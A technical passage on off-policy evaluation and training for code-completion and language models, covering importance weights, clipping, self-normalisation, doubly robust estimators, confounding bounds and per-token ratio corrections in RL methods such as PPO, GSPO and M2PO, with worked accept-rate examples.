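Training uses only the first row and moves the model towards A, although B is better for users as a whole. A falls below the 25% threshold for the excluded users, so they would be better off with no suggestion. The gradient is correct for the people who supplied the data, and more data from them won't help. Exploration won't help either, because the excluded users have already seen both styles and the company can't train on their responses.

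A partial remedy is to give more weight to participating users who resemble the excluded ones, for example in programming language and project size. This works only if participants and excluded users with the same measured characteristics also have the same preferences, and a company can't check this from the training data. If its terms allow it to count accepts for other purposes, it could compare the two groups' accept rates for each style without training on anyone's code.

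Whether users share their data by default affects how much data is missing. The plugin that de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi studied collected code only from users who opted in. Of more than a million requests for completions, about 200,000 included code and were good enough to use. An opt-out default like GitHub's probably keeps more people in the data, but those who leave do so deliberately, so they are more likely to differ from the rest.

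## Reweighting logged decisions for a new policy

A company that has just trained a new checkpoint may want to use millions of logged user decisions about an older checkpoint's suggestions to estimate how well the new one would do, or to train it further. The older checkpoint, which produced the log, is called the logging policy, and the new one is called the target policy. Data from a different policy are called off-policy. Their raw accept rate describes the logging policy, so each record needs a weight that corrects for the difference between the two policies.

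### The importance weight

Suppose the logging policy shows a suggestion 20% of the time in some context, and the target policy would show it 60% of the time. The log then has a third as many records of that suggestion as the target would have produced, so each one should count three times. This factor is the importance weight:

*w* = π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*)

Here π is the target policy and π₀ is the logging policy, so π₀(*a* | *x*) is the propensity of the recorded suggestion. The mean of *w* × reward over all records, including those where *w* is zero, estimates the target policy's average reward.

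In the earlier example, habitual accepters took 480 of 800 A's and 140 of 200 B's, and sceptics took 20 of 200 A's and 120 of 800 B's, so the raw accept rates were 50% for A and 26% for B. The propensity of B was 0.2 for accepters and 0.8 for sceptics. For a policy that always shows B, an accepter's B record therefore has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, a sceptic's has 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and every A record has 0. The estimates are

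always B: (140 × 5 + 120 × 1.25) / 2,000 = 42.5%

always A: (480 × 1.25 + 20 × 5) / 2,000 = 35%

Both match the rates calculated earlier for an even split.

The same correction works for training. For a target policy that picks each style half the time, the weights are 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for B and 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for A. The weighted accepts come to 425 for B and 350 for A, so the gradient is (425 − 350) × 0.5 / 2,000 = +0.019 per display. Without the weights, it was −0.06.

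To prove that the estimate is right on average, write out what the log contains:

(1) average of *w* × reward = average over *x* of Σₐ π₀(*a* | *x*) · [π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*)] · *r*(*x*, *a*)

(2) = average over *x* of Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *a*)

Line 2 is the target policy's average reward. The proof needs three conditions:

- **Known propensities.** The π₀ in the weight has to be the probability with which the system really chose the suggestion, or it won't cancel. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to reconstruct the propensities of a deployed health coach after the fact, and warns that this can bias the estimates.
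- **Support.** Every suggestion the target policy might make must have had some chance of entering the log. If π₀ is zero for one of them, its term is missing from line 1.
- **No unrecorded influence on the choice.** In line 1, *r*(*x*, *a*) is the average reward if everyone in context *x* saw suggestion *a*, but the log contains only the people who did see it. The two averages can differ if the record leaves out a confounder. In the example, *x* has to include the user's group.

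### How much data is left

The 2,000 records are worth far fewer when we evaluate "always B". Half of them have a weight of zero, and the 200 B records from accepters carry half of the total weight. The usual summary is the effective sample size:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 2,000² / (200 × 5² + 800 × 1.25²) = 2,000² / 6,250 = 640

So the weighted log is about as informative as 640 displays from a policy that always shows B. An average over 640 such displays would have a standard error of 1.95 percentage points, compared with 2.05 for the self-normalised estimate described below and 2.9 for the plain weighted mean. The formula uses only the weights, so it does not account for how rewards vary with them.

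The effective sample size depends on how the editor chose its suggestions. If it had shown each style to each group half the time, the effective sample size would have been 1,000. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers usually take the log as given, although the logging probabilities greatly affect the error in finite samples.

The variance also grows as the two policies move apart. The weights average 1, and the average of their squares is Σₐ π(*a* | *x*)² / π₀(*a* | *x*) in each context. This equals 1 if the policies are identical and is larger otherwise. Suppose the logging policy shows B 20% of the time in a single context:

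| Target's probability of B | Weight of a B record | Average squared weight | Effective share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 40% | 2 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 60% | 3 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 3.25 | 31% |
| 100% | 5 | 5.00 | 20% |

The effective sample size can also be high when the estimate is unreliable. If the logging policy showed some suggestion one time in a thousand, a log of 500 records has a 61% chance of not containing it at all. The log then also lacks the enormous weight that would have lowered the effective sample size.

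### Clipping, normalising and baselines

The simplest repair is to cap the weights. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) replaces each weight *w* with min(*M*, *w*) for some limit *M*. With positive rewards, this makes the estimate too low by the sum of (*w* − *M*) × reward over the records whose weights exceed *M*, divided by the total number of records.

Clipping can reverse the ranking of the two policies. With *M* = 3, the estimate for "always B" falls by 140 × 2 / 2,000 = 14 points to 28.5%, while the estimate for "always A" falls only from 35% to 33%, so A looks better again. This happens because clipping reduces the weight of accepters who saw B and sceptics who saw A, the records that correct the confounding.

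*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) drops records with very large weights altogether, but reports how much they could matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true value is between the clipped estimate and the clipped estimate plus (1 − the average remaining weight). Dropping records with a weight of 5 leaves an estimate of 7.5% for "always B" and an average weight of 0.5, so the range is 7.5% to 57.5%. For "always A" it is 30% to 80%. These ranges are valid but too wide to choose between the styles.

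They also separate the uncertainty caused by the dropped records from sampling noise. The company should randomize more if most of the uncertainty comes from the dropped records, and collect more data of the same kind if most of it comes from sampling noise.

Bottou and colleagues tested the method on Microsoft's Bing search engine. For five weeks they randomly varied the minimum score an advertisement needed for a prominent position, and collected 22 million result pages. They used these pages to predict what would happen if the minimum were 18% lower. The predictions closely matched the results from a second group of pages that had the lower minimum. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

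Another repair divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

self-normalised estimate = Σ(*w* × reward) / Σ*w*

In the example the weights add up to 2,000, so self-normalising doesn't change the estimate. But suppose that by chance accepters had seen B 220 times instead of 200 and accepted 154 of these. The plain estimate would rise to 920 / 2,000 = 46%, and the self-normalised one only to 920 / 2,100 = 43.8%.

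Self-normalising introduces its own bias. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's reward, which reflects the logging policy rather than the target. The bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records. For "always B" with 2,000 records, it is about −0.03 percentage points, which is negligible.

During training, the self-normalised version also limits how much a policy can be overrated for repeating the log, as Swaminathan and Joachims show in a second paper, *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. Their example, with rewards in place of losses, has 100 contexts and 100 possible suggestions, and the logging policy picks suggestions uniformly. The right suggestion for each context earns 2 and any other earns 1, so no policy can average more than 2. Suppose the log holds ten records from ten different contexts. A policy that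 repeats the logged suggestions gets a weight of 100 on every record, so its plain estimate is at least 100. Training would pick this policy although it has learned nothing. The self-normalised estimate can't exceed 2, because it is a weighted average of observed rewards. The average weight is an easy-to-compute warning sign, since it should be close to 1 and here is 100.

In their first paper, Swaminathan and Joachims also penalize policies whose estimates are noisy. Training then stays closer to what the log can support.

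A baseline can reduce the noise further. Because the weights average 1, the estimate

β + average of *w* × (reward − β)

is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that the best β does at least as well as self-normalising in large samples. Self-normalising turns out to be nearly the same as setting β to the target's own average reward, here 0.425. The best value is the covariance of *w* and *w* × reward, divided by the variance of *w*. In the example that is 0.67, close to the accepters' rate of 70%, because their records have the largest weights. Estimating β from the same log brings back a small bias, which splitting the data removes.

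### The doubly robust estimator

Instead of weighting, one can train a model to predict the reward of any suggestion in any context, and average its predictions for the target policy. This is the direct method. It has little variance, but any error in the outcome model goes straight into the result. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two. They start from the predictions and use the weights only to correct them:

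average of [ Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) · *q*(*x*, *a*) + *w* × (reward − *q*(*x*, logged suggestion)) ]

where *q* is the outcome model's prediction. To see what can go wrong, let π₀ be the true propensity and *e* the one used in the weight, so *w* = π / *e*. In a given context, the average of the estimate is

(1) Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) · *q*(*x*, *a*) + Σₐ π₀(*a* | *x*) · [π(*a* | *x*) / *e*(*a* | *x*)] · [*r*(*x*, *a*) − *q*(*x*, *a*)]

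Subtracting the true value, Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *a*), leaves the error:

(2) Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) · [*q*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *a*)] · [1 − π₀(*a* | *x*) / *e*(*a* | *x*)]

The first bracket is zero if the outcome model is right. The second is zero if the propensities are right. Either is enough, hence "doubly robust". (The proof treats *q* and *e* as fixed beforehand, for example because they come from a separate part of the data.)

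For "always B", take a bad outcome model that predicts the raw 26% for everyone, and bad propensities of 50% for everyone:

| | Right propensities | Wrong propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome model | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong outcome model | 42.5% | 26% |

In the top right corner, the predictions match each group's accept rate, so the faulty weights have nothing to amplify. In the bottom left, the wrong model's estimate is 26%, and the weighted corrections add 16.5 points. If the model and the weights are both wrong, the result is the confounded figure again.

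In practice both are usually somewhat wrong, and the product in line 2 reduces the error in that case too. If the outcome model is 10 points too high and the second bracket is 0.1, the error is 10 × 0.1 = 1 point.

Dudík and colleagues compared the methods on nine classification datasets, revealing the result for only one randomly chosen label per example. The direct method was clearly biased, and the doubly robust estimate was less noisy than weighting alone. They knew the propensities exactly, which is the favourable case.

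For the 2,000 records in the example, the methods compare as follows:

| Estimate for "always B" | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 0 | 2.9 |
| Weights capped at 3 | −14 | 1.8 |
| Self-normalised | −0.03 | 2.1 |
| Best fixed baseline | 0 | 1.9 |
| Doubly robust, right outcome model | 0 | 1.8 |
| Trial that shows B 2,000 times | 0 | 1.1 |

Capping the weights gives the same standard error as the doubly robust estimator, but the resulting estimate is useless, so a low standard error is not evidence that a fix has worked.

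### When there are too many possible suggestions

An editor chooses among an enormous number of possible texts, most of which will never appear twice. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) concludes that limiting the size of the weights is often not enough with so many options, because the log covers only a small fraction of them.

One solution is to compute the weight for something coarser than the exact output. At Bing, Bottou and colleagues used the probability of the displayed advertisements instead of the probability of the scores used to place them. Users don't see the scores, so this doesn't bias the estimate of clicks. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) applies the same idea to a system that picks a prompt for a language model. Users react to the sentence the model generates, so the paper computes weights for sentences instead of prompts.

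Grouping similar suggestions can preserve more of the data. Suppose the old policy writes `sum(prices)` 19% of the time and `sum(p for p in prices)` 1% of the time, and the new policy does the reverse. Weighting each version separately gives weights of about 0.05 and 19, and the effective sample size is under 6% of these records. If we treat both as "adds up the prices", the weight is 20% / 20% = 1 and we lose no data. But this is right only if developers accept both versions equally often. If they accept the second less often, the estimate for the new policy is too high. *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Chandak, Liu and Lee, 2025) learns the similarities from the log instead of fixing them by hand, and reports lower error on one synthetic and one real dataset.

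The results are discouraging for longer texts. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) collected a Llama model's answers to 4,961 chatbot prompts and tried to use them to rank five policies: the original model, the same model with a different random seed, a larger model, one with a different prompt, and one that was deliberately unhelpful. For the last three, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the estimates put only 47% of policy pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

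Landesberg and Narayan had expected the smoothing to work. They say it failed because it evens out the weights but can't supply answers the old model rarely wrote. Only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were of the kind a changed policy typically produces.

The propensities were also unreliable. The copy of the original model had an effective sample size of 26% when it should have been near 100%, apparently because recomputing the probability of a finished text doesn't reproduce the original value.

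The method that worked had each policy write new answers and a cheap language model grade them, after its grades were calibrated against GPT-5's. It ordered 94% of pairs correctly, and adding the weighted log in a doubly robust estimate did not improve the result. An editor can likewise generate new suggestions for old contexts, but there is no record of whether developers would have accepted them, so it would have to rely on predicted decisions.

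Landesberg and Narayan think weighting may still be viable for short outputs, nearly identical policies and choices between a few tools. Code completions are often short and successive checkpoints are probably similar, so weighting is more promising for Tab than for a chatbot, though they didn't test a system like Tab. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes evaluating language models without text probabilities. It uses optimal transport, a family of methods for comparing two distributions by how far one would have to move to match the other.

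### Systems that always show their top suggestion

Many systems always show the most probable suggestion instead of drawing one at random. The propensity of that suggestion is then 1, whatever probability the model gave it. For example, if the model gives `sum(prices)` a probability of 60% and the editor shows it every time, its propensity is 1, not 0.6.

Weighting fails with such a log because the log lacks support, meaning it has no records of some suggestions the new policy would show. The policy from the first example shows `sum(prices)` 60% of the time and `len(prices)` 40% of the time. Their accept rates are 50% and 20%, so the policy's average accept rate is 38%. The log contains only `sum(prices)`, and each record has a weight of 0.6, so the plain estimate is 30% and the self-normalised estimate is 50%. More data of the same kind would not correct either estimate.

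Translation services had this problem because they showed only their best translation. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) trained on such a log anyway. They set every propensity to 1 and maximized the average of each logged translation's reward multiplied by its probability under the new policy. This objective is highest when the new policy gives every logged translation a probability of 1, including the bad ones.

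Normalising the probabilities across the batch means that giving one translation more weight leaves less for the others. But the policy can still score well by putting all the weight on the few best-rated translations and ignoring the other sentences. Lawrence and colleagues therefore added an outcome model, which also predicts ratings for translations that are not in the log.

On German talks translated into English, normalising alone raised the BLEU score, which measures similarity to a human translation, by 0.7 points. The best version with an outcome model gained 2.0 points, and a system trained on the human translations gained 2.8. In a repeat of the experiment with random logging, the best version gained 2.1 points, only slightly more than before.

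They explain that this can work without support because the same phrase gets different translations in different sentences, so the log as a whole contains alternatives even though no single sentence does. Something similar may hold for code, where an editor that never offers `len(prices)` here will offer `len(items)` in another file. But this requires the model to generalize correctly from one context to another, and nothing in the log guarantees that. The feedback was also simulated from the human translations, so it had none of the noise or confounding found in real users' feedback. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that without full support, one can always construct cases in which learning fails however large the log is.

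A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017), called online learning unrealistic for commercial systems because it adds latency and because companies want to test an update before releasing it. Cursor avoids both problems by collecting a batch of decisions under a fixed checkpoint and testing Composer's next checkpoint before release.

Recent papers propose substitutes for randomness when the logging policy is deterministic. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the randomness in what users click on. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) builds a stochastic model of advertising auctions, even though the highest bidder always wins them. If a company can randomize a small share of its suggestions, doing so is safer because it replaces an assumption with a known probability.

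### When something unrecorded influenced the choice

If the editor draws every suggestion itself and logs the true probability, hidden influences are unlikely. They arise when someone or something else affects which suggestion is shown, for example when developers pick the model from a menu. A developer with a difficult codebase may choose the strongest model and still reject most of what it writes.

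Weights can't correct for a factor that isn't in the log. If the log in the two-group example had omitted the user's group, every propensity would have looked like 50%, and weighting would have returned the misleading estimates of 50% for A and 26% for B.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, ask instead how much a hidden factor of limited strength could change the answer. They assume that the true odds of choosing a suggestion differ from the recorded odds by at most a factor Γ. If the recorded propensity implies an inverse weight of *W* = 1 / π₀, the true one lies between

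1 + (*W* − 1) / Γ and 1 + Γ(*W* − 1)

With Γ = 1.5, a recorded propensity of 20% could really be anything from 14% to 27%, and a weight of 5 anything from 3.7 to 7. The highest possible accept rate comes from giving accepts the largest weights and rejects the smallest, and the lowest from the reverse. If we also require the weights to add up to 1,000 in each group, the true rate is between 36% and 47% for B and between 32% and 38% for A. (Kallus and Zhou normalise over all records of a style rather than within each group, which gives wider ranges.)

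The ranges overlap, so we can no longer tell from the log which style is better. Ignoring sampling noise, B is certain to be better only for Γ up to about 1.37. More records wouldn't narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty is about how the data were generated.

The log doesn't determine the right Γ either. Kallus and Zhou suggest comparing it with the effect of recorded factors. In the example, the user's group moves the odds by a factor of 4 from an even split, so it would be rather bold to assume that everything unrecorded moves them by a factor of less than 1.37.

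They then choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over the current one. If Γ is large enough, the chosen policy is no worse than the current one, apart from sampling error, and it keeps current decisions where the evidence is too weak to support a change. Their medical example shows why this caution might be useful. An observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, but in a randomized trial the treatment was stopped early because heart disease had risen.

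A small experiment can produce an estimate instead of bounds. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study the case where users choose which language model to use. They assign models at random for a small number of requests to learn how people rate a given output, and rerun every model on stored contexts to see what it would have written. They prove that these two steps are enough to estimate each model's value. The large log of users' own choices isn't required, but it can make the estimate less noisy.

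How much logged ratings add to a randomized experiment depends on the experiment's size. Jin and Syrgkanis simulated logs and experiments from summaries that a language model had graded, and measured how far the recommended model fell short of the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomized ratings the shortfall was 0.0170, and adding 2,000 logged ratings cut it to 0.0128. With 200 randomized ratings the shortfall was 0.0121, and adding the log didn't reduce it. The method assumes a single exchange in which the output depends only on the recorded context, so it doesn't cover an agent that works with a user over many turns.

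### What weighting cannot repair

Weights change how much each record counts, but not the reward in it. If developers accept plausible code that turns out to be wrong, a perfectly weighted estimate gives the new policy's accept rate very accurately but doesn't measure how often its code has bugs.

Rewards from a model may also be accurate for the old policy but wrong for the new one. Landesberg and Narayan's calibrated judge was about right on average for most of their policies, but it overrated the deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend collecting 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new policy to check the judge's accuracy.

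The weights also leave the mix of users and contexts as it was when the log was recorded. Suppose the share of habitual accepters has since fallen from half to a fifth. The accept rate for "always B" is now 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 15% = 26%, but the weighted log still gives 42.5%. A second weight, each group's share today divided by its share in the log, can correct this. It is 0.4 for accepters and 1.6 for sceptics. The correction works only for groups that the log identifies and contains. If users have since adopted a new programming language, the log has no records of it to weight.

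Finally, like the earlier test of a stricter filter on old logs, weighting assumes that people won't respond differently once the new policy is live. Bottou and colleagues made this assumption explicit by asking how Bing would have performed with other settings if neither users nor advertisers had reacted to the change.

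## Off-policy correction for generated text

An importance weight compares how likely two policies are to make the same suggestion. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a suggestion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the weight is a product too:

*w* = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ

ρₜ = π(*yₜ* | *x*, earlier tokens) / π₀(*yₜ* | *x*, earlier tokens)

Here *yₜ* is the *t*-th token, π₀ is the policy that wrote the suggestion, and π is the policy in training. Small per-token differences between the two policies compound. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. If it makes each token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.006.

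The weights still average 1, so a few suggestions with very large weights balance many with tiny ones. The table shows the effective sample size as a share of the logged suggestions, assuming that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed. Under this assumption, the share is e^(−*n*σ²), where *n* is the number of tokens and σ is roughly the typical relative difference between the two policies' token probabilities.

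| Tokens | σ = 1% | σ = 5% | σ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 78% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 8% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 37% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Exact importance weights are therefore practical for short completions from similar checkpoints. But an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in one session, and with exact weights most of the log then contributes little to the update, even if the two policies are nearly identical.

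### What per-token weights leave out

Most training code avoids the product by weighting each token by its own ratio. If *R* is the reward, one suggestion contributes the following to the gradient:

exact: *R* × (ρ₁ × … × ρₙ) × Σₜ ∇log π(*yₜ* | *x*, earlier tokens)

per token: *R* × Σₜ ρₜ × ∇log π(*yₜ* | *x*, earlier tokens)

The per-token version in effect evaluates each token as if the old policy had written everything else. It doesn't account for how often the new policy would reach that point in the text, which depends on the ratios of the earlier tokens, or how the new policy would continue from there, which depends on the ratios of the later tokens.

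Suppose that after `sum(`, the old policy writes `prices)` 20% of the time and the wrong name, `price)`, 80% of the time. Developers always reject `sum(price)`, but they accept `sum(prices)` 50% of the time and the alternative, `len(prices)`, 20% of the time. Under the old policy, completions starting with `sum(` therefore had an average reward of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, less than the 0.20 for `len(prices)`. The new policy writes `prices)` 90% of the time, which raises the average for `sum(` to 0.45. With per-token weights, `sum(` is still credited with 0.10, so training moves the policy away from it. The exact weight includes the ratio for the variable name, 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which raises the 0.10 to 0.45.

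The error is small when the policies are close. Per-token methods therefore usually come with a rule for limiting extreme ratios.

### Clipping and truncation

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the basis of many of these methods, maximizes this objective for each token:

min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

*A* is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common choice ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

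According to Lambert, a token contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive and its ratio is already above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 0.8. The objective is flat in both cases, and the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction. Every other token contributes its usual gradient, multiplied by ρ × *A*. This includes tokens with a negative advantage and a very high ratio, so verl, an open-source training library, adds another limit at 3 by default.

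PPO normally takes a few training steps on a fresh batch, so the ratios start at 1 and clipping matters only after the policy has changed. With old data, the ratios already differ from 1 at the start, so PPO can discard a token before the model has learned anything from it.

Truncated importance sampling caps each token's ratio as described in the previous section, often at 2, and every token still contributes. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) cites a 2008 paper by the statistician Edward Ionides for the technique.

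The next table shows both methods applied to `sum(prices)`, split into three tokens. The last four columns give the number each method multiplies the token's usual gradient by. That gradient includes the advantage, which in this example is 0.75 for an accept and −0.25 for a reject.

| Token | Old and new probability | Ratio | Exact weight | PPO, accepted | PPO, rejected | Truncated at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
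| `sum(` | 0.30, 0.75 | 2.50 | 2.63 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| `prices` | 0.80, 0.84 | 1.05 | 2.63 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| `)` | 0.90, 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The policies differ mainly in how likely they are to start with `sum(`. If the developer accepts, PPO no longer reinforces that choice, only the variable name and the bracket. Truncation keeps most of the signal. Both methods give the variable name and the bracket far less weight than the exact calculation does.

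### Separating the old policy's two roles

In PPO the old policy appears in the denominator of the ratio because it produced the data, and it is also the centre of the range within which the new policy may move. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, point out that the second role is harmful when the data are old, because it pulls the model back towards a version that was worse. Their system, AReaL, generates text on some machines while others train. It clips around a more recent policy, π_prox, which is the model just before the current training step:

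(π_prox / π₀) × min( *uA*, clip(*u*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* ), where *u* = π / π_prox

Suppose the model gave `sum(` a probability of 0.70 just before this step. The first factor is 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33, and *u* is 0.75 / 0.70 = 1.07, which is within the range. The accepted token is weighted by its full ratio of 2.33 × 1.07 = 2.5, whereas ordinary PPO gave it zero weight. Engineers can also truncate the first factor.

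AReaL can load new weights while the model is generating an answer. Fu and colleagues prove that an answer generated by several versions of the model in turn is equivalent to one generated by a single combined policy. To use such an answer, the training code needs each token's probability under the version that generated it.

### Sequence ratios and clipped weights

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole response because the reward applies to the whole response. It clips the geometric mean of the token ratios, (ρ₁ × … × ρₙ)^(1/*n*), which keeps long and short responses comparable. For `sum(prices)` this is 2.63^(1/3) = 1.38, which also differs from the exact weight. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the whole suggestion would contribute nothing to the update if the developer accepted it.

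GSPO's default range is much narrower, from 0.9997 to 1.0004. For a 10,000-token response, this corresponds to exact weights between 0.05 and 55, but for a three-token completion, the upper limit is an exact weight of only 1.001. A code editor that used the default would discard almost every accepted completion that the new policy had made more likely.

Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO) limits each token's ratio and then treats it as a fixed number that multiplies the gradient, so no token drops out of the update. With limits of 0 and 2, its multipliers match those for truncation in the table. Lambert explains that CISPO and GSPO come from organizations training large mixture-of-experts models, whose token ratios are particularly unstable. These models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts.

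Another method, tapered off-policy REINFORCE, applies no correction to responses with a positive reward. For responses with a negative reward, it caps the sequence ratio at 1, so a bad response gets no extra weight even if the new policy has made it more likely.

### The pull towards the old policy

Old data also create a bias that depends on the average reward. Take the one-weight policy from the first section, which chose `sum(prices)` 60% of the time and `len(prices)` 40% of the time. Developers accept them 50% and 20% of the time, and an accept earns 1. Suppose the policy has since reached 70% for `sum(prices)`, but training continues on the old log without weights. The average update is

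0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.034

while the true gradient is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.063. At about 79%, the uncorrected update falls to zero and training stops, although the best policy would always choose `sum(prices)`.

When the average reward is positive, training pulls the model back towards the old policy's mix of suggestions, because it reinforces the logged suggestions on average. When the average reward is negative, training pushes the model away from that mix. The threshold reward can have either effect, depending on whether developers' acceptance rate is above or below the threshold.

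In this example, subtracting the average reward of 0.38 as a baseline removes the pull and gives an update of 0.072. With on-policy data, baselines only reduce noise. Marek and Ryabinin's score centring removes the pull at every token by subtracting the average of ∇log π, calculated with the old policy's probabilities, from the gradient of the chosen token. Storing the old policy's probability for every possible token would take too much space, so the practical version stores only the probabilities of the most likely tokens and estimates the rest. Lambert says many leading labs have quietly reported using score centring, which can be combined with truncation.

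GRPO's baseline, the average reward over a group of answers, removes much of this pull. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives this type of update without assuming that the data came from any particular policy. A code editor has no group of answers to average, so it depends on a good estimate of the baseline.

### Three sources of mismatch

**Staleness** is the most obvious reason for the two policies to differ. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates updates made while the model is generating an answer from those made while the finished answer waits for training. Inline completions take a fraction of a second to generate, so nearly all their staleness comes from waiting for the user, the batch and the next deployment. An agent that works for hours can accumulate both kinds.

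**Numerical differences** between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model remain even when both use identical weights. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM, which generates text quickly, with FSDP, which is used for training. For some tokens, one assigned a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. Training that was supposed to be on-policy was therefore off-policy. The team corrected for the difference with truncated importance sampling. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, this correction improves training at standard precision and stabilizes it when the generator uses heavily rounded numbers to save time.

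A fixed cap may not suit every stage of training. *AIS* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes while a model is training on school mathematics, and proposes adjusting the strength of the correction for each sample. Liu, Li and Fu (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, warn that speeding up generation can create a mismatch that makes training collapse without an obvious cause.

Engineers can also reduce the mismatch at its source. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes recording which experts the generator used and making the training software use the same ones, unless the choice looks implausible. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) combines this matching with truncated ratios. Cursor also found that using faster but less exact division in one low-precision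 format made training diverge after about 100 steps.

**Sampling settings and filters** change the probabilities after the model has computed them. Suppose the model gives `sum` 60%, `len` 25%, `max` 10% and everything else 5%. With a "top-p" setting of 0.8, the system keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 80%, here `sum` and `len`, and rescales them to 71% and 29%. A log that records 60% for `sum` has the wrong propensity, and `max` can never appear in it. Yao and colleagues had to modify vLLM because the version they used didn't return the adjusted probabilities. *Stale but Stable* (2026) switched this filtering off in its experiments so that every token remained possible.

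Choosing between several candidates also changes the probability that a suggestion is shown. If an editor draws two suggestions from a policy that writes `sum(prices)` 60% of the time and `len(prices)` otherwise, and always shows `sum(prices)` when it is among them, users see it 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time. This is the correct propensity, and it can't be calculated from the text's token probabilities alone.

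The context can also change between generation and training, because agents often work from a shortened or summarized history. *RTPO* (2026) shows that computing the new probabilities from the full history gives the wrong ratio in this case, and that the error grows in later turns as the model's context omits more of the history. The training code should use exactly the same context the model had during generation.

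Redeploying frequently reduces only staleness, so a company that releases a new checkpoint every hour still needs to match its sampling and training software and log the true sampling probabilities.

### How much staleness training tolerates

In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested how delay between generating an answer and training on it affects learning. They stored each answer and trained on it once, after a fixed number of further updates, up to 256. As the delay increased, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary GRPO learned mathematics more slowly and reached lower accuracy.

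The old data still contained useful information. When the researchers removed clipping, the model trained on data 256 updates old did much better than the clipped version and sometimes matched on-policy training, but it eventually collapsed. They traced the clipped version's poor results to the tokens that clipping discarded, which were mostly tokens where the model had been unsure what to write. Such tokens tend to be the most informative.

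Their method, M2PO, discards only the most extreme tokens, until the average of (log ρ)² among the tokens subject to clipping is at most 0.04 across the batch. It would probably keep `sum(` from the earlier table. If the batch had 100 tokens subject to clipping and the other 99 had ratios near 1, the average would be only 0.008. M2PO reduced the share of discarded tokens from 1.22% to 0.06% and matched on-policy accuracy with data at least 256 updates old. The tests covered six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, eight mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark.

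Later results for M2PO are less favourable. *GAC* (2026) compared methods using data 16 updates old, and M2PO scored 4 to 5 percentage points below on-policy training on Qwen3-8B. The study's new method, which controls how gradients align, scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training. Ordinary GRPO collapsed when the data was 32 updates old. In *AsyncOPD* (2026), which trained a model to match another model's token probabilities, neither M2PO nor AReaL's objective consistently beat a simpler weighted objective without clipping. Each new method tends to do best in the study that introduces it, so 256 updates is not a safe general limit.

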